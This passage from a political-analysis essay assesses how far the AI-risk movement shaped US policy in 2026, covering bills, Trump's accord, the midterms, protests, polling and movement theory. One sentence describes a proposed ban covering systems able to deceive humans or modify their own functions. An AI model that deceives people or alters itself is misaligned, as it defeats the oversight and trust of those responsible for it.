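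Senators of both parties were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. Their draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Reporters covering Congress in early December did not count it among the three serious proposals then under consideration.

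The most radical proposal came on 23 September from Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their bill would ban "superintelligence", which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. The ban would be permanent, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Other advanced AI development would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing a model to the public.

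Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that their bill would also ban systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Read literally, this might cover some models that companies already sell. The Alliance for Secure AI, though sympathetic, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban. Sanders and Casar count as champions under the test because they have worked on measures, whether or not those measures are likely to pass.

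Some members rejected the warnings outright. The top Democrat on one House committee told Solender, on condition of anonymity, that Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher whose post started the alarm, was "wrong". The member said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member still supported a special committee on AI, partly because their own staff would then not have to learn the subject.

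Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had publicly proposed such a committee, and Lieu had pitched it privately to the House Democratic leadership. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create it. Many other Democrats promised to take up AI in 2027 if they won control of Congress. They were in the minority in September, so those promises did not yet require them to do anything.

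### Trump's statements and actions

On 14 September Trump wrote on his social network that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". He compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced, and promised that nobody would stop AI during his term. Eight days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that whoever won the race to superintelligence would win overall.

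Trump's administration had already intervened more directly in the release of frontier models than Biden's ever did. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models and stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models. Obernolte, Franklin, Lieu and Sam Liccardo, another California Democrat, asked what legal authority the department had used (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

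The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these and other steps amount to de facto licensing. That description may be too strong for a system that Congress has never authorised and companies can't easily predict. But the steps show that a hostile speech from the president is a poor guide to what his officials will do. Reagan softened his language during the nuclear freeze campaign before he changed much policy, whereas Trump's administration acted while his language remained dismissive.

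On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026), he also ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", without changing the legal definition. He had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

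The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a deadline risks the administration's displeasure rather than a legal penalty.

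Trump has put some political effort into measures that may reduce the risk, but he is not a champion in the sense used here because he denies that the risk exists and describes AI mainly as a contest with China. He could still sign a bill if someone presented it as a matter of security or of beating China.

### The midterms and the new proposals

Miller (2026) reported in *Balance of power latest* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They gained nine Senate seats, for a total of 54. With the two independents who sit with them, they will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44. By 5 December, they had won 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with two races undecided. The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027.

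New proposals followed within weeks. Beyer and the California Democrat Sara Jacobs published an outline of the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, on 19 November, and a full discussion draft by early December. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, also on 19 November. On 3 December Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. He had published a statement about the "existential threat to humankind" in September, and in less than three months he went from supporting frontier AI regulation to writing a licensing bill.

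In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills and judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest. The table also includes the earlier proposals still before Congress, and none of the bills in it is law.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main powers | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department tests models before release | Introduced September 2025 |
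| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Homeland Security can order a shutdown in an emergency | Introduced July 2026 |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Permanent ban, and a pause until a new department issues rules | Unveiled September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (D) | Independent evaluation, power to block dangerous models, no binding safety standards | Summary released November 2026 |
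| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Government approval before release, with independent evaluation | Introduced December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, power to block models | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits and maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

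None of the three newest bills would override stronger state laws, which reverses the bargain behind the original FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override. He is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. Dropping the override resolved the movement's main objection to the bill, but it may also have taken away the main reason for a Republican to sponsor it.

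### Republican votes and a presidential signature

Only a few Republicans have championed the issue, and they have mostly supported different bills. Blackburn, Hawley, Obernolte, Franklin, Moran and Maloy have each drafted or sponsored a measure. Blackburn's proposal would require large developers to write protocols for managing catastrophic risk and report to the Department of Homeland Security, but it would override state laws on the same subject, according to her office. Only Maloy has put her name to one of the three newest bills.

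Republican sponsors also tend to give reasons that have little to do with extinction. Maloy said companies should "show they've done their homework", and that the bill left room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Obernolte and Franklin talked about clear national rules and innovation. More Republicans might join for these reasons, but they could also be satisfied with a much weaker law than the movement wants.

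Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If all 56 members of the Democratic caucus voted for a bill, four Republicans would have to join them. Hawley could plausibly be one, depending on the bill. If Trump vetoed it, an override would need two-thirds of each house, assuming everyone votes.

| | Votes needed | Democratic caucus | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, to end a filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
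| Senate, to override a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| House, to pass a bill | 218 | 260 to 262 | 0 |
| House, to override a veto | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |

These figures include every Democrat as a supporter, but the anonymous committee member's comments make that doubtful. Democrats also disagree about what to pass, with different plans from Trahan, from Schiff, and from Sanders and Casar. Committee chairs will have a large say in which plans get a hearing. Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and so the likely next chair, published her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes. That makes her a more useful ally than most, although her framework is not yet a bill.

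The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act would pass early in 2027. He expected the defeat to make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and thought Trump himself might sign something that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. But the defeat could also make Republicans less willing to defy him, because those who survived such a bad election mostly represent safe seats, where they may have more to fear from a primary challenger backed by Trump than from a Democrat.

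The sponsors also have little time. Bills that the current Congress has not passed lapse on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after becoming law, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Even if Trump signed it in March 2027, most of its requirements would not apply until September 2028, two months before the election for his successor.

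## What the model implies for the AI risk movement

By December 2026 the AI risk movement had many more champions than a year earlier, but it still had few members. Far more Americans were campaigning against data centres, mostly because of electricity bills, water and noise.

### Protests about catastrophic risk

PauseAI, the best-known protest group, wants to halt the development of the most capable models. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose March 2023 open letter inspired the group's name. Two PauseAI organisers, da Rui and Fournes, claim in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the group has thousands of supporters in more than 15 countries, on less than $600,000 over three years.

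The protests have been small. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers in London on 28 February 2026 and called it the largest protest yet about AI. Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco in March (Tech Newsday, *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, 2026). Only about two dozen people came to a rally in San Francisco on 17 September, nine days after the Anthropic warnings that alarmed Congress (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). The largest turnout was about 1,000, at a PauseAI rally on 21 November (Mills, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, 2026).

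According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, attendance in Britain had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, the February march of 300 people would have grown to about 700 by 21 November. If the February and November events are comparable, September's warnings added a few hundred people at most. The Townsend pension movement had enrolled more than 1 per cent of American adults by early 1936, equivalent to over 2.5 million people today.

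Some of these protesters had other concerns. People in 50 cities and campuses walked out on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development, but KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes signs about data centres' use of water. Irreplaceable, which organised the walkout, came from climate, civil rights and union leaders. The sign-up page for London's December march, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists surveillance, misinformation, copyright and the environment, and does not mention extinction.

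### Extinction, jobs and power bills

Many people say they are concerned about AI threatening human survival when pollsters ask about it, but fewer mention the risk unprompted. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's comparison of surveys, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. About 9 per cent named AI, while 58 per cent named climate change.

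Fear of extinction also does little to make people act. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to do something about them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay, gives the results on a scale where the most mobilising harm scored 100:

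| Harm | Willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The trial took place before the September warnings and outside the United States, so the gap may be smaller among Americans now. But the trial's ranking fits where Americans have organised. According to the same essay, more than 800 community groups are fighting data centres in 49 states, and their number more than doubled in the first three months of 2026.

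These groups have also won votes. In November 2026, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local data centre measures across ten states, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). In the mediation model, this is assertive action. The morning after the vote, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, Hashim reports. A shortage of computing power might slow AI development, which the risk movement wants, but companies might also build elsewhere.

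Even this larger movement is sparse by the standard of the pension study. Eight hundred groups average fewer than two per congressional district, while a state needed 30 Townsend clubs per district to count as well mobilised.

### Employees and campaign money

The AI risk movement has an unusual source of pressure in AI companies' own staff. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender reports that several current employees agreed in public. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and campaigners took that figure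 to Downing Street, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

Piven and Cloward would see these employees as having power because the companies can't do without their work. A strike by a few hundred senior researchers might disrupt an AI company more than any march could. So far, employees have signed letters and a few have resigned, which puts much less pressure on the companies than a strike would.

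Safety campaigners also gained money. According to Gage, AI-focused political action committees had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million coming from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules.

| Group | Main backers | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Two venture capitalists, OpenAI's president and his wife | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
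| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All 11 of their targets lost |

The last result is less impressive than it sounds because the 11 targets were ten people (both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio), and nine of them were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. Party also explains most of the other results. In one Florida district, Leading the Future supported a Democrat, Public First supported a Republican, and the Democrat won. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

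The spending was also a weak way to threaten officials over AI. In *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, Curi (2026) found that Public First and Leading the Future spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on advertisements that largely avoided AI. A legislator who loses to such a campaign may fear the donors without learning that voters care about catastrophic risk.

### Scoring the conditions

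The scores below apply the model to the federal government on a scale from 0 (fully absent) to 1 (fully present). They are judgements, and another researcher could reasonably set most of them 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower.

| Condition | 2023–24 | 2025 | Jan–Aug 2026 | Sept–Dec 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation on catastrophic risk | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Protests grew from dozens of people to about 1,000 |
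| Assertive action | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Heavy campaign spending, but few advertisements about AI |
| Friendly government | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Biden acted, Trump reversed him, and the new Congress sits only from January |
| Capable, sympathetic agency | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A small testing body without power to compel companies |
| Democratic obstacles | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Nearly all adult citizens can vote, and patronage is rare |
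| Issue on the agenda | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Bipartisan bills by July, then alarm in September |
| Credible claims | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Warnings from insiders and real incidents |
| Favourable opinion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Broad support for rules, but other issues come first for most voters |
| **Mediation formula** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.2** | **0.3** | The lowest of the required parts |

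The formula uses only the first five rows. The agenda and credible claims come from Amenta's longer list for far-reaching national demands, and public opinion comes from the joint-effect model.

Low mobilisation keeps the score down in every period, although in 2025 the lack of any partner would have done so too. If the new Congress raised the score for a friendly government to 0.6, the formula would still give 0.3. Adding the data centre campaigners to the movement might raise mobilisation to 0.4, which is still below the midpoint. According to the formula, the movement still lacks organised supporters, so the obvious account of 2026, in which it had lacked only champions and then found them, fits the model badly.

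A low score means that if Congress passes a strong law soon, the movement's organised strength is unlikely to be the main reason. Congress could still pass a law, since policy can change by other routes, as it did in many of the pension states.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's two bills on catastrophic AI risk allow a comparison within one state.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
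| Governor, party majorities and sponsor | Newsom, Democrats, Wiener | The same |
| Street movement | Very small | Very small |
| Governor's expert report | None | Published, and used in the bill |
| Federal rules | Biden's reporting duty in force | Revoked |
| Main duties on developers | Ability to shut models down, no release at unreasonable risk | Publish safety plans, report incidents, protect employees |
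| Outcome | Vetoed | Signed |

The model's conditions were nearly the same in both years, so they can't explain why one bill failed and the other passed. Each year, a friendly party had full control and there was no mass movement. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said in 2024 that its protests were often tiny because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

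The best explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 is that SB 53 was weaker. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 also applies to large developers, so its coverage can hardly have been what made it acceptable. The main thing SB 53 left out was a duty that could have stopped a model's release. A few months later, New York's governor negotiated the same kind of duty out of the RAISE Act, and her party also controlled the legislature.

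Other explanations remain possible. By 2025 the federal government had dropped its own rules, which gave states more reason to act, and the expert report meant Newsom could sign a bill that partly followed his own advisers. But those changes would also have helped a bill as strong as SB 1047, and Wiener did not introduce one. The two bills fit Amenta and colleagues' view that smaller demands need fewer favourable conditions. They also suggest that while the movement is small, a friendly party will give it disclosure rules more readily than power over releases.

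### Movement influence or a sudden shock?

The number of champions grew faster than a movement could plausibly have caused. Congress reacted within three days of Coxon's post, while the rally in San Francisco the following week was small enough to fit in a classroom. A sudden shock would have produced the same sequence of warnings, new bills and the November result, though a researcher who saw only that sequence might credit the movement.

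Two examples support the shock explanation, and neither required a protest. Engagious (2026), a firm that tested messages about AI in August, had not expected to need a real case of harm to make catastrophic risk plausible to people, but its message worked much better when it added an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trahan similarly cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason for her bill.

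The movement may still have affected what the shock produced. Several bipartisan bills already existed in September, so alarmed members had something to support. Years of quiet work had come before that. Transformer credits insiders with Biden's order and Britain's AI Security Institute, and the essay on extinction messages says ControlAI, a British campaign group with a team of three, persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians to back safety measures. Coxon's warning also came from a company where many staff already took the risk seriously. But much of this is lobbying and expert advice, which the sceptics would expect to work without a mass movement.

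Analysts also disagree about how AI affected the November elections. Hashim thinks it did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result can't be used to separate fear of extinction from anger about electricity bills. Voters can also call an issue important without changing their vote because of it, so the poll is compatible with Hashim's view.

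Officials may respond to a threat that never existed, as when they overestimated the Townsend vote in 1936. If members of Congress believe that AI cost their colleagues seats, they may act on that belief even if it is wrong. Comparing members can test whether the movement contributed. If those who took up the issue in September came mainly from districts with organised groups, or had dealt with campaigners before, the movement probably helped. If they were spread evenly, the shock is the better explanation.

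### Advice for the lean years and predictions for 2027

| View | Advice while champions were few | Prediction for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Political mediation | Organise voters by district, threaten seats, use ballot measures and friendlier states | Movement pressure adds little to a law until many more voters organise |
| Joint effect | Win over politicians and the public before relying on protest | Protest matters only if it grows while allies and opinion stay favourable |
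| Disruption | Withhold something that companies or officials need | Concessions on data centres, few on frontier models |
| Public opinion | Make voters care more about the risk | A law passes if concern lasts, with or without marches |
| Institutional politics | Work through parties and agencies | Congress can pass a bill, but Trump controls the agencies and the veto |

Before 2026 the movement mostly followed the institutional advice and got quick results, which Trump and European lawmakers then reversed or delayed. A larger constituency might have made those reversals politically riskier. The turn to elections in 2026 is closer to what the mediation model recommends, but it relied on donors more than on voters. Few campaigners tried disruption. In August 2026 police or guards removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After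 Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The occupation was too short to do OpenAI much harm.

If Congress passes a strong law in early 2027, as Hashim predicts, that would mainly support the views that stress parties and public opinion. The details of the bill would be better evidence of whether the movement is having an effect. It probably is if members facing organised voters insist on binding standards while others settle for disclosure.

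### Earlier attempts to apply movement research

In 2023, *Go Mobilize* compared AI protest with the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. Its author, who had taken part in AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours researching the campaign's history and surveyed six historians. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Several governments then banned particular GM crops, and Europe approved no new ones from 1999 to 2002.

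The GM protests were small, like those about AI, but they had help from Green parties in government, from national rules that let one country act before the others, and from events such as the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Dolly had nothing to do with food, but the news made genetic technology seem more alarming. *Go Mobilize* concluded that the biggest problem for AI protesters was their lack of political allies, and that a dramatic event might change their prospects. It gave the example of a strike by AI safety researchers, and Coxon did something similar three years later.

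That was a good forecast, though one case can't show that AI will follow the same course. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a related study of historical precedents, argued that GM crops and nuclear power were misleading examples because policymakers never thought them vital to national competitiveness. On this view, AI is more like the railways, and officials have to understand the danger themselves. If they respond only to public worry, they may pass measures that calm people without reducing the risk.

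Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), goes further and argues that building a movement would do harm. Useful policies change as the technology does, but a mass movement can't easily change its demands and might drift towards more popular causes. Leicht also warns that officials treat a few thousand active voters as a sign of wider feeling, but will stop if they suspect that donors organised those voters.

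The mediation model supports the last point. Leicht credited the Senate's 99 to 1 vote for state AI laws to opposition that looked genuine. But signals can be hard to read when nobody organises them. Da Rui and Fournes describe a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. They answer the fear of drift with a federation whose centre can withdraw the PauseAI name from a local group. That protects the name, but the centre still can't control the wider anti-AI movement.

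People who do want a movement disagree about its message. Trippenbach and colleagues' *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends starting from harms such as lost jobs, since people avoid thinking about death and find exponential change hard to picture. Leicht's warning applies here, because a public that mobilises over jobs may get a law that covers only jobs. The essay on extinction messages replies that laws can broaden, as Britain's did after the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful material online, though that change took years.

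### Where the comparison with earlier movements breaks down

Townsend's recruiters lived on what members paid, so the organisation's money was evidence of support. AI safety has depended on a few rich people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the cause over a decade. Donations can buy an audience. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid a creator to make drew 1.6 million. But watching a video doesn't make someone a member, and a legislator can't tell from a view count who will vote.

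The movement also has no defined group of beneficiaries. Pensioners knew they stood to benefit and could see whether their cheques arrived. Everyone, including people not yet born, would gain from a lower risk of extinction, so no particular group has a reason to organise. Leicht points out that nobody could see the benefit either. Researchers could record whether a law passed but would struggle to tell whether it provided the collective benefit.

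In most of the earlier cases, the movement and its opponents were different people. *Go Mobilize* observes that anti-GM protesters had no friends at Monsanto, the seed company they attacked. Anthropic, by contrast, builds frontier models, warns about them and funds candidates who favour regulating them. OpenAI's president funds the other side. Such warnings are unusually credible because they seem to go against the speaker's interest. But they also let opponents say that a company is seeking rules its smaller rivals can't afford, and they leave campaigners unsure whether to confront the company or work with it.

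International competition makes AI policy resemble military policy, where movements have had little success. Officials who believe in the danger may want their country to reach the most powerful systems first, as *Go Mobilize* noted of Rishi Sunak, so concern about risk does not reliably predict support for a pause. Da Rui and Fournes want a treaty that binds every country, but PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia.

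Speed may be the most serious difference. British campaigners formed a committee against the slave trade in 1787 and needed two decades to end the trade. PauseAI UK's director has called abolition a hopeful lesson, and Transformer replies that the same pace would be too slow for anyone who expects human-level AI soon. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes an imagined march of a million people through Westminster. If turnout doubled every seven months from 300 in February 2026, it would reach a million in late 2032. If Coxon is right about the end of the decade, Americans will choose only one more president before then.
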